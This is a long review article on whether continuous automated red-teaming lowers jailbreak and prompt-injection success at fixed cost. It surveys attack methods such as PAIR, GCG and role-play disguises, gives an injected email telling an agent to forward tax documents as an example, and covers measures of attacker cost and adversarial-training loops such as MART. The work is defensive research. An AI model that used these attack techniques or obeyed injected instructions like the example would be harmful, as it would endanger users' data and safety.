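# Does continuous red-teaming lower jailbreak success at fixed cost? The published evidence

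## What continuous red-teaming is and what fixed cost can mean

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, borrowed the practice from computer security because people can often prompt a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. People used to do much of this testing by hand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team automated part of its testing when it had too many products to test by hand.

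Continuous automated red-teaming goes further. Software attacks a model, the developer uses the successful attacks to retrain the model or the filters around it, and the software attacks again. Each round should make the model harder to break. Whether it does, and at lower cost than one thorough effort before release, depends a good deal on how attacks and costs are counted.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

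A jailbreak is an input by which a user (the attacker) gets around a model's safety training and obtains help that the developer meant it to refuse. For example, an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon might present the request as a scene in a novel.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that lack the authority to direct it. When a company builds a product on a model, it writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user types a request. The model may also fetch web pages, emails or the output of other programs. All of this reaches the model as text, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that instructions and data do not travel in separate channels. The model can therefore follow an instruction in a web page as if it came from the company or the user.

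An injection is direct if the user writes it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injections from jailbreaks by what they ask for. A direct injection asks for something the model may do in general but has higher-priority instructions not to do in this setting, while a jailbreak asks for something the model should never do. In one example from *SoK* (2026), a user gets a support bot to recommend a competitor. This breaks the company's rules, but developers don't train models to refuse all shop recommendations. A model that resists every jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to direct injections.

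An injection is indirect if it sits in a web page, an email or a tool's output. In an example from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, an attacker sends an email that tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents. When the user, who is the victim here, later asks the agent to summarise unread mail, the agent reads the attacker's message too. In the terms of *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), the person behind a jailbreak or a direct injection is at least an authenticated user of the system, whereas the email's sender has no authority to instruct the agent.

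Jailbreaks and indirect injections also call for different responses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE*, a study of training agents against indirect injection, that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse. Under an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate and the poisoned email is among the messages the agent must read to fulfil it, so the agent has to ignore the injected text, use the rest and finish the task. An agent that halts when it reads the email protects the tax documents but doesn't summarise the mail. If agents defended themselves this way, anyone could disable a stranger's assistant by sending that person an email with an injection in it.

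A single text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection because, as *SoK* explains, people define a jailbreak by its goal and target but define prompt injection by how it works. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that people often conflate the two. The distinction matters when weighing evidence because much of the strongest published work on continuous red-teaming concerns prompt injection, and a gain there is not by itself a gain against requests for harmful content.

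### The loop, step by step

The continuous red-teaming loop has four steps: generate attacks, judge them, update the defence, and attack again. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, built a small version for jailbreaks and published its settings in enough detail to follow one cycle.

First, an attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all. The defender, a small open model from Microsoft's Phi family, responded to each attack.

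A judge then marked each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. A judge can be a model, a program or a person; Tava used a classifier, a model that only sorts answers into classes. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the loop collects attacks that never worked, and the defender learns nothing useful from training on them.

For the update, Tava turned successful attacks into training examples, at most 64 at a time, each pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one. This is called adversarial training. Tava also used up to 32 pairs from ordinary requests, because a model trained on attacks can easily start to over-refuse, meaning it refuses legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

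Then the attacker targeted the updated defender. The attacker had also changed by then, because each turn's results pushed it toward attacks that had succeeded. Tava ran twelve rounds, each with two attacker turns and one defender update.

The update can change the model or the safeguards around it. OpenAI also uses the attacks it finds to improve monitoring and the safety instructions it places in the model's context. Some developers train attacker and defender against each other at the same time, which is called self-play. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) scaled this up at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. The underlying idea is older than chatbots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks and describes the same alternation of search and retraining. It warns, however, that this training is "not a silver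 bullet" and that robustness in image recognition has stayed largely unsolved for a decade.

The usual alternative is a single round of testing before release, in which a team attacks the model and the developer repairs what the team found. NIST cautions that an evaluation of this kind measures vulnerabilities at one moment, and that the results may change when somebody invents a new attack or the model gains abilities. It says continuous evaluation after release can help. Repetition could be useful even without new attacks or abilities, because later rounds test the repaired model and can expose what the repair missed or broke. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used repeated rounds of breaking and fixing on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, have this in mind when they write that continual attack and defence "may be more effective at raising the cost of attacks" than one round, but they report no test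 comparing the two.

### Red-teaming that only measures

A red-teaming loop can run for a long time without changing the target model. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), an attacker gets a set number of tries at a task, and the attack improves from try to try while the target stays the same. After each failure, the target model generates a criticism of the attempt, the attacker uses it to revise its text, and the experimenters reset the environment.

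*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is a larger measurement study. It covers four families of automated jailbreak attack, 7,826 harmful requests and three released Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On the prompts that each model answered, an adaptive search, which refines its attempts based on the model's replies, succeeded at rates of 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% respectively. One-shot persuasion succeeded at 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. These figures show that a newer version can be easier to break, but they cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had retrained the models on the successful attacks.

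Companies sometimes divide the work along the same line. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. So a company may truthfully say that it red-teams its models continuously when only the measuring is continuous. Red-teaming can lower the attack success rate (ASR) only if its findings are used to change the model or its safeguards. ASR is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals the attacker reaches within a stated number of attempts.

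### Three meanings of "fixed cost"

Security engineers usually try to make breaking a system cost more than it brings in, rather than promise that nobody can break it. Bullwinkel and colleagues and OpenAI both state this aim for language models. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the cost of the attack. Jailbreak attempts that succeed for one request in twenty on the first try may succeed for most requests by the thousandth. "At fixed cost" can mean at least three things, depending on whose cost is meant.

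Fixed cost can mean a fixed attacker budget, which limits the queries, tokens, computation, hours or money an attacker may use on a goal. The experimenter allows, say, 100 queries per harmful request, measures ASR under that limit before and after the hardening, and reports the drop. This is the natural way to test whether the model has become harder to break, but it leaves out the resources the developer used to harden it.

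Fixed cost can mean a fixed defender budget, which is what a developer spends on finding attacks, retraining and running safeguards. Suppose two developers have the same model and the same budget. One runs ten rounds of the red-teaming loop. The other collects one large batch of attacks on the original model and retrains once. It is not obvious which of them ends up with the more robust model. Retraining and retesting in every round costs money, so the developer who retrains once can afford more attacks. But the loop's later attacks target weaknesses that survived the earlier repairs, while the large batch may contain a thousand variations on a weakness that the first hundred examples would have fixed. Anyone who recommends continuous red-teaming over a single effort of the same size is claiming that the loop produces the more robust model.

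Fixed cost can also mean holding the model's usefulness and running cost constant. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a study also has to measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that a defended model still completes when nobody attacks it. When He and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to resist indirect injections, its completion of ordinary tasks fell from 40.21% to 15.46% in the worst of four training set-ups. Running cost is easier to overlook, but it can affect ASR too. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) plots attack success against the computation that the defending model spends while it answers. In one test, attack success rose at first as computation grew, then fell toward zero. On one set of harmful requests, more computation did not, at first glance, help. Where it does help, a developer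 can make a model more robust by letting it think longer, but this adds computation to every request. If a hardened model also thinks for twice as long as its predecessor, part of its gain may come from the extra computation rather than the red-teaming.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first two of these questions differ. A company allows an attacker 100 queries on each of 200 harmful requests, and the attacker succeeds on 80 of them, an ASR of 40%. The company then runs ten rounds of the loop at $20,000 a round. When it repeats the test with the same 100 queries per request, the attacker succeeds on 24, an ASR of 12%. With the attacker's budget fixed, this is a clear and worthwhile reduction.

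The experiment doesn't show whether the company should have spent its $200,000 on the loop or on one big batch of attacks and one retraining. Nobody tried a single effort of that size, which might have brought ASR down to 25%, 12% or 8%. Suppose the company also tested the model after the first round and found an ASR of 28%. It had spent only $20,000 by then, so the drop from 28% to 12% shows that ten times the money bought more robustness. That could be true even if repetition itself had no benefit, so the two figures can't be treated as a comparison of one-off and continuous red-teaming at the same cost.

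### What a decisive experiment would need

The invented case lacks a control arm that is red-teamed only once. To add one, the experimenters would start with two copies of the same model. They would put one through the loop and give the other a single round of attack and retraining, using the same attacking software, judge and training method for both.

For a fixed-cost comparison, total defender spending must be equal in both arms. This includes the cost of training and running the attacker, generating the defender's answers, judging them, any human checking, and every retraining run and the tests that follow it. A study that equalises only the number of attacks doesn't account for the cost of the extra retraining in continuous red-teaming.

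After training, both models should face attackers with equal budgets. Some attackers should be adaptive, meaning that they know how the defence works, refine their attacks through repeated queries, or both. Replaying old attacks would mostly test whether training had covered them.

The attacks in that final test should also be new to both arms. The loop's attacker evolves along with its defender, so if the test used the attacker from the last round, only the looped model would have trained against similar attacks. A fair test uses held-out attacks, which the experimenters keep out of training altogether. They should preferably hold out whole methods of attack, since a familiar method is much easier to resist even when the wording is new.

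Both models also need a test of benign utility. For indirect prompt injection, one such test is not enough. He and colleagues ask that an agent decline the injected task, complete the user's task while under attack, and complete ordinary tasks when there is no attack. If one model is safer but less useful than the other, we can't say which is better until someone decides how much the lost usefulness matters, or tunes both models to the same level of usefulness and tests them again.

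Tava's design already contains several of these parts. Its arms share a random seed and a schedule, it includes 56 ordinary prompts to guard against over-refusal, and it has both a defender that learns and, in a separate arm, one that never changes. But the frozen defender receives no training, so it cannot stand in for a one-off effort. Tava was designed to study how varied the attacker's output remains, so it scored the regular test attacks against the *untrained* defender in every arm. This makes the attackers comparable, but those scores don't measure the defender's progress. Each arm also ran only once, so luck could account for some of any difference between them.

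The extension would need fairly few resources. Over its 24 turns, the attacker in the frozen arm collects successful attacks on an unchanged model, just as a one-off effort does. Twelve updates with at most 64 attack examples each use at most 768 examples in total. Training the frozen defender once on that many of its own failures, with the same share of ordinary requests mixed in, would produce the missing control. Running each arm several times and then testing both defenders against attackers that neither had faced would give the comparison.

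## How attack success and attacker cost are measured

To compare a model from a red-teaming loop with one that its developer retrained once, experimenters need to measure both attack success and attacker cost. Researchers measure these differently, and the choice of measure can change the result. In the invented company's test, the attacker gets up to 100 queries on each of 200 harmful requests and succeeds on 80 of them. If it stops at each success, after 50 queries on average, it sends 4,000 queries on those 80 requests and 12,000 on the other 120. The same test then gives an ASR of 40% per goal (80 of 200 requests) and 0.5% per attempt (80 of 16,000 queries).

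### Success per attempt and success per goal

Someone who wants one particular thing from a model, and has an evening to get it, cares less about ASR per attempt than about ASR per goal within a budget. There is a simple link between the two if every attempt on a goal has the same probability of success, p, and no attempt affects another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

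1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and 100 attempts give about 63%.

The number of attempts also affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose a developer halves p from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles the attacker's expected number of tries needed for a first success from 100 to 200. Over 100 attempts, ASR per goal falls from 63% to 39%, but over 1,000 attempts it falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%.

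Current leaderboards use budgets of this kind. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks, including indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers but says it pays for the public evaluations itself (Gray Swan, 2026). According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, Nemotron's figure would correspond to about 17% per attempt, so the same model could look much safer on a leaderboard that allowed only one attempt.

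### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

Some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on half of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts at each goal now reach only 43% of the goals, because more attempts don't help with the other half.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a study of a jailbreak defence, provides data for checking the formula. An automated attacker that works out its own strategies broke an undefended eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 67.5% of goals within three attempts, 81.7% within five and 90.8% within ten. The three-attempt result implies a p of about 31%, which gives a predicted success rate of 97.6% within ten. At that rate, the attacker would have failed on about three of the 120 test goals, but it failed on eleven. For the defended version of the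 model, the same calculation predicts 34% within ten attempts, and the attacker reached 38%. The difference is about five goals and could be due to chance.

Extra attempts can also stop helping. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, developed attacks on a small open model and tried them on a larger one. Success rose over the first few steps, then levelled off at 15% of goals, and more computation on the small model didn't raise it.

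Attackers who learn from refusals can do better than the formula suggests, because their later attempts improve. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, ASR against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, although it fell for three Amazon models. The formula explains why a study has to state its number of attempts, but it is poorly suited to converting results from one budget to another. Readers don't need that conversion when a study reports ASR at several budgets.

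### How judge errors shift the result

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless answer as one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study of commercial models by the non-profit FAR.AI, checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks. With those error rates, the ASR that a study measures is

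true ASR × 0.764 + (1 − true ASR) × 0.023

With this judge, a true attack success rate of 40% would show up as about 32%, and a true rate of 1% as about 3%. Because the judge understates high rates and overstates very low ones, it makes a successful defence look less successful than it was.

False alarms matter more when the attacker gets many attempts. If each harmless answer had a 2.3% chance of being flagged as a jailbreak, independently of the others, a model that was never jailbroken would appear to fail on 21% of goals within ten attempts and on 90% within 100. The true rates are probably lower, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise. In the FAR.AI sample, the judge wrongly flagged none of 100 answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but 4.6% of the non-jailbroken answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so errors may not cancel out when a study compares models. They also may not cancel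 out when a developer compares a model with its hardened successor, if training has changed how the model phrases its answers. When a study reports a very low ASR under a large budget, people need to read the answers that the judge counted as successes.

### Counting computation instead of queries

A limit of ten queries doesn't account for how much computation each attempt takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the attacker's floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it processes. An eight-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about four trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. They add the computation for any model that helps write the attack, for any gradients (calculations of how small changes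 to the input would change the output), and for the judge.

The study covers three families of attack:

- JailBroken draws on eight stock disguises for a request, such as role-play.
- PAIR has an attacker model rewrite the request after reading the target's reply.
- GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the target more likely to comply. It needs access to the model's weights, and one step can involve running the target more than a hundred times.

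For each attack and model, the experimenters raise the query limit in stages up to ten. At each stage they plot the share of goals the attacker has reached against the average computation spent per goal. They call this a risk-compute curve and derive two figures from it. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the attack first reaches half of the goals, and it is infinite if the attack never does. Average efficiency is meant to measure the risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. The published definition divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which would give an average risk with no unit, but the results are reported in risk per TFLOP. The efficiency figures are therefore safer for ranking attacks and models than for more exact comparisons.

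The experiments used ten open models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with ten runs of each set-up. The extra compute needed to break a bigger model depended heavily on the attack. When the Qwen2.5 model grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold under GCG, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, but only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs under JailBroken. JailBroken's attack success rate (ASR) within ten queries fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.94.

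Later training could also undo earlier gains in resistance to attack. The JailBroken attack succeeded on 50% of goals after Tulu 3 was trained on example answers, 67% after the next training stage and 90% after the last. A developer who hardens a model and then trains it for another purpose has to test it again.

### One model before and after safety training

The most useful comparison for judging red-teaming is between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, the same model with additional safety training. Each cell below lists the result for Qwen3-4B first, then SafeRL.

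| Attack | ASR per goal within ten queries | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Average efficiency (thousandths of risk per TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.98 → 0.75 | 31.3 → 44.8 | 16.6 → 7.6 |
| JailBroken | 0.86 → 0.83 | 21.2 → 24.5 | 22.1 → 16.0 |
| GCG | 0.36 → 0.67 | never reached → 189.0 | 0.9 → 2.1 |

Whether the training seems to make the model more or less robust depends on the attack used to test it. Under PAIR, ASR fell by 23 percentage points and reaching half of the goals took 43% more computation, but ASR nearly doubled under GCG. Even under PAIR, the gain depends on the budget, because the original model was more robust at low levels of computation.

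Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the split to SafeRL's training attacks, which were in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The same thing could easily happen in a red-teaming loop, because its attacker produces only some kinds of attack. If the developer also measures progress with that attacker, ASR can fall each round while resistance to another attack method gets worse.

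How much the GCG result matters depends on the attacker. Even against the safety-trained model, GCG needed nearly eight times as much computation as JailBroken to reach half of the goals. An attacker trying to minimize computation would have used JailBroken both before and after the training, and would have needed only 16% more computation afterward. Testing with PAIR alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of the training, even leaving GCG aside. An attacker with plenty of computation has more reason to try GCG, and ten steps is few for a method that other researchers run for hundreds.

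Averages can also hide categories of harm in which a model is easier to attack. With the JailBroken attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk against the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between categories. Harassment was among the categories that took the most compute, and cybercrime was among those that took the least. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the original.

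### Cost per success

Dividing the attacker's average spending per goal, including failed goals, by ASR gives the average spending per success. Suppose an attacker spends 10 queries per goal on average and succeeds on 50% of goals. Each success then takes an average of 20 queries. After hardening, the attacker spends 40 queries per goal and succeeds on 10%, so each success takes 400. Miah and colleagues call the ratio of the second figure to the first the Defense Robustness Index. Here it is 20, because queries per goal rose fourfold and ASR fell fivefold.

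The paper's own defence, TRACE, trains a model to check the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before it answers. Its index ranged from 3.1 to 121.9 across seven attacks. Cost is measured in turns for some attacks and in attempts or search steps for others. That is acceptable within a ratio, but the underlying costs can't be added up or compared across attacks. The index also varies widely for other defences. A filter called NBF multiplied the cost of one attack by 31 and the cost of another by 1.1.

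The highest values need particular care because the index depends on fewer successful attacks as a defence improves. The 121.9 comes from an attack called ICON, whose ASR fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which is two successes on 120 goals. With three successes the index would have been about 81, with one about 240, and with none it would have been infinite.

Cost per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. Failed attacks usually run to the experimenter's limit, so changing the limit changes the mean spend even if the model stays the same. The average also assumes that the attacker values every success equally. If a model complies immediately with half of the goals and never with the other half, the cost per success looks low, but an attacker who wants something from the second half will fail however much they spend.

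The index also does not measure the effect on ordinary users. Miah and colleagues trained a variant of TRACE with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless requests. It cut one attack's ASR to 0.8%, compared with 20.8% for the full version. The variant would have ranked higher on attacker cost alone, but it refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 7.0% for the full version.

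### Discounting repeated queries

Queries may cost an attacker more than computation, because each one gives the company that runs the model another chance to notice. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a cost-aware ASR on this basis. A failed attack scores 0. A successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls to the target after the first and N is the most that the experiment allows. An immediate success scores 1, a success halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and a success at the limit scores 0.8. The cost-aware ASR is the average of these scores over all goals.

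In tests on three older open models, GCG scored 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points lower on the new metric than on ordinary ASR, for instance about 45% instead of 54% against Vicuna. A persuasion attack that makes only one call scored the same on both. PAIR's score was exactly a fifth lower against every model, falling from 60% to 48% in one case and from 17% to 13.6% in another. This is because PAIR always ran to its limit of 20 steps in these experiments, so every success received the maximum discount. For PAIR, the new metric therefore adds no information beyond ordinary ASR.

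The formula assumes that every further call makes detection more likely, and that later calls add more risk than earlier ones. Menon and Cheng chose the 0.2 themselves and didn't measure detection. They say that the effectiveness of particular detection methods remains to be evaluated. Because each attack has its own N, a success at the end of PAIR's 20 steps gets the same discount as one at the end of GCG's 250, although GCG has made many more calls by then. An attacker with the weights can also run GCG on a private copy, where no company is monitoring the calls. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the ordinary ASR next to the discounted one, which lets readers undo the discount.

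### The price of a universal jailbreak

Real attackers spend time and money. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the time. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, though the institute eventually jailbroke every system it tested. An ASR with no time limit would have stayed at 100% throughout and would not have reflected this 42-fold increase.

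FAR.AI estimated prices in dollars in a July 2026 study of universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker pays for the search once and can then reuse the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues required success on at least 75% of requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

The study started with 67 building blocks for attacks, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the domain's full set of 72. The main results cover four companies' leading models.

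| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

In the last column, the $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An average can't be calculated for a model where none were found, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not the amount FAR.AI spent. It comes from using the repeated-attempt formula in reverse. If three in every 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 draws would find at least one about 95% of the time. None were found, so the true share is probably smaller, and an attacker searching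 the same way would probably have to pay at least $14,200.

The same bound applies wherever the random search found no successful attack, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also depends partly on the size of the search, since ten times as many failed attacks would have given a higher bound for the same models.

To convert failures into dollars, Timm and colleagues built a more detailed model of a careful attacker, who screens each candidate on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The model also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by random search than ten separate tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Without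 the screening, it costs $719 to $954. For Grok's cyber domain, the detailed model gives $206, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24.

The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions tested, but the dollar amounts changed and shouldn't be taken as market prices. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that the amounts count API credits, the fees for querying a model. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. A skilled attacker would pay considerably less. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

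The judge's errors probably lowered the counts. If its misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would have scored about 76%, barely enough to pass. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown because, after review, the human-checked sample of answers from those companies' models contained no real jailbreaks. The study also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, citing cost. The zeros therefore apply only to fixed attacks built from mostly public techniques, and a patient adaptive attacker might do better.

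The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses scores rather than prices in its draft scheme for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, raters score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how easy it is to find and on how easy it is to use, and also give it two scores for severity. These ratings are coarser than a dollar estimate, but they separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it.

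### Comparing companies

The study by Timm and colleagues does not show whether continuous red-teaming caused the more than hundredfold gap between companies. It tested finished products and did not record how often each company attacked its own model, what the company did with the successful attacks or what it spent. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated work on layered defences, and they point to safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in May and July 2025. That work may well have included a red-teaming loop.

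The companies also start from different models, use different filters and may tolerate different amounts of over-refusal, which the ranking does not measure. A company that installed good filters once could stop most of a fixed set of public techniques without running a red-teaming loop. Another could run a loop every week to test for prompt injection and still do badly on weapons questions.

The testing conditions also varied slightly. The technical report lists different reasoning settings, different limits on answer length and two separate weeks of testing, although FAR.AI's announcement describes the conditions as identical. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The researchers noticed possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of answers under the tightest length limit, and the two strongest models ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first round of attacks, which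 if anything should have made them easier to break.

Comparing two versions of a model from one company removes some of the differences between companies. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the expert's attacks had found ten on Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and random search found more on it overall than on Grok 4.3. The two strongest models had no universal jailbreaks, but neither did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so this test was too easy to show whether the newer models had improved.

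FAR.AI's July figures appear to be its latest, but other leaderboards have newer results. In August 2026, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on F5's own index, much as FAR.AI had done. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. Google's position also looks different on Gray Swan's December tracker, where two Gemini 4 models did best against indirect prompt injection. These models are newer than the one FAR.AI tested and faced a different threat, so the two results don't conflict. xAI rose from last place to third within a few releases, but the rankings don't show whether the company ran a red-teaming loop in between or simply added a better filter.

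## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining in research experiments

Academic researchers can run a red-teaming loop themselves, usually on small open models, and publish the results. The main experiments measure harmful answers to a user's requests, not prompt injection.

### How one round works

One of the earliest full loops comes from Meta. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, began with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had no specific safety training. One copy became the attacker and the other the defender. People wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts to start the process, and Ge and colleagues kept some of these back for testing. Each round then had four steps:

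1. The attacker receives a prompt that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The defender answers the new prompts, and two judges score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. If an answer scores low on safety, the prompt counts as a success. The attacker trains on pairs of prompts, with the old one as input and the successful new one as output, so it becomes more likely to write prompts like those that worked.
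4. The defender trains on its own best answers, meaning those that score high on both safety and helpfulness.

In the next round, the attacker starts from its latest successes and faces the updated defender. The helpfulness score is meant to discourage over-refusal. In one example, the defender declined to write an insulting tweet. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't enter the training set.

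Under these rules, a successful attack trains only the attacker. The defender learns from prompts it already handled well, which seems an odd way to repair weaknesses. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this. In the first round, when few answers were good enough, they also had the defender answer with safety instructions before the prompt, then trained it on the better answers. In the last round, they generated several answers to each prompt so that more prompts would have at least one good answer.

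### Most of MART's gain came early

MART ran for four rounds. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety judge.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 held back from the starting set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 2,312 from an Anthropic dataset | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
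| The attacker's own new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the 752 prompts, the first round removed 120 of the 236 unsafe answers, and the fourth removed eight. The fourth round also needed extra computation because the defender answered each prompt several times. Later rounds still helped, but a developer paying for each round would have got much less for the money from the fourth than from the first.

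Ge and colleagues stopped there because an attacker that succeeded only 10% of the time no longer produced enough training data. The low success rate could mean that the defender had become robust, or that the attacker could no longer generate new kinds of attacks. They suggest adding other attack methods or human red-teamers at that point.

The measured improvement also depends on who judges the answers. The same safety judge chose the training examples and scored the tests, and unsafe answers on the 752 prompts fell by 85% by its scores. By human ratings, they fell by a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The human figure is more reliable, since the defender may have learned to improve its scores in ways that didn't make its answers safer. Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on one test and hardly changed on another.

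MART had one useful control, an attacker that wrote prompts from examples but never trained on its successes. This attacker found the fewest failures and improved the defender least, so updating the attacker seems to have helped. But MART didn't compare repeated rounds with training the defender once on the same total amount of data. The human-written prompts were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the defender.

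### Adversarial training in 2024

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a test collection and an adversarial training method, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) calls Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. *HarmBench* reported that the method achieved state-of-the-art robustness against GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters.

Robustness to GCG is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. When Ge and colleagues used GCG as the attacker in their loop, it drew the most harmful answers in the first round but became less effective once the defender had trained on its strings. That training brought only mediocre gains on ordinary prompts. Conversely, SafeRL's training on natural-language attacks gave it limited protection against GCG.

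Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, searches for a broad collection of attack prompts rather than the single most effective one. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) argue that such searches can still concentrate on weaknesses that are easy to find, and they try to prevent this with their own loop.

### Retraining the victim to widen the search

Active Attacks builds on a GFlowNet, a training method that rewards an attacker for finding many different prompts instead of only the best one. A classifier estimates the probability, r, that the victim model's answer to a prompt is harmful. The attacker should then write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

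p_ref(x) × exp(r / β)

where p_ref(x) is the probability that a reference language model would write x, which keeps the prompts readable, and β is a constant that Yun and colleagues set to 0.1. With that setting, a prompt with r = 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of an equally natural prompt with r = 0.5. So even an attacker built for variety will spend most of its time on the easiest weaknesses.

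Yun and colleagues remove those weaknesses during the search. After every 1,000 training steps, they train the victim to refuse the successful prompts collected so far. This pushes r toward zero for those prompts, so the attacker's training no longer favors them. Yun and colleagues also reset the attacker to its starting state so that earlier learning doesn't carry over. A full run has 5,000 steps, split into five attack phases with four victim updates in between.

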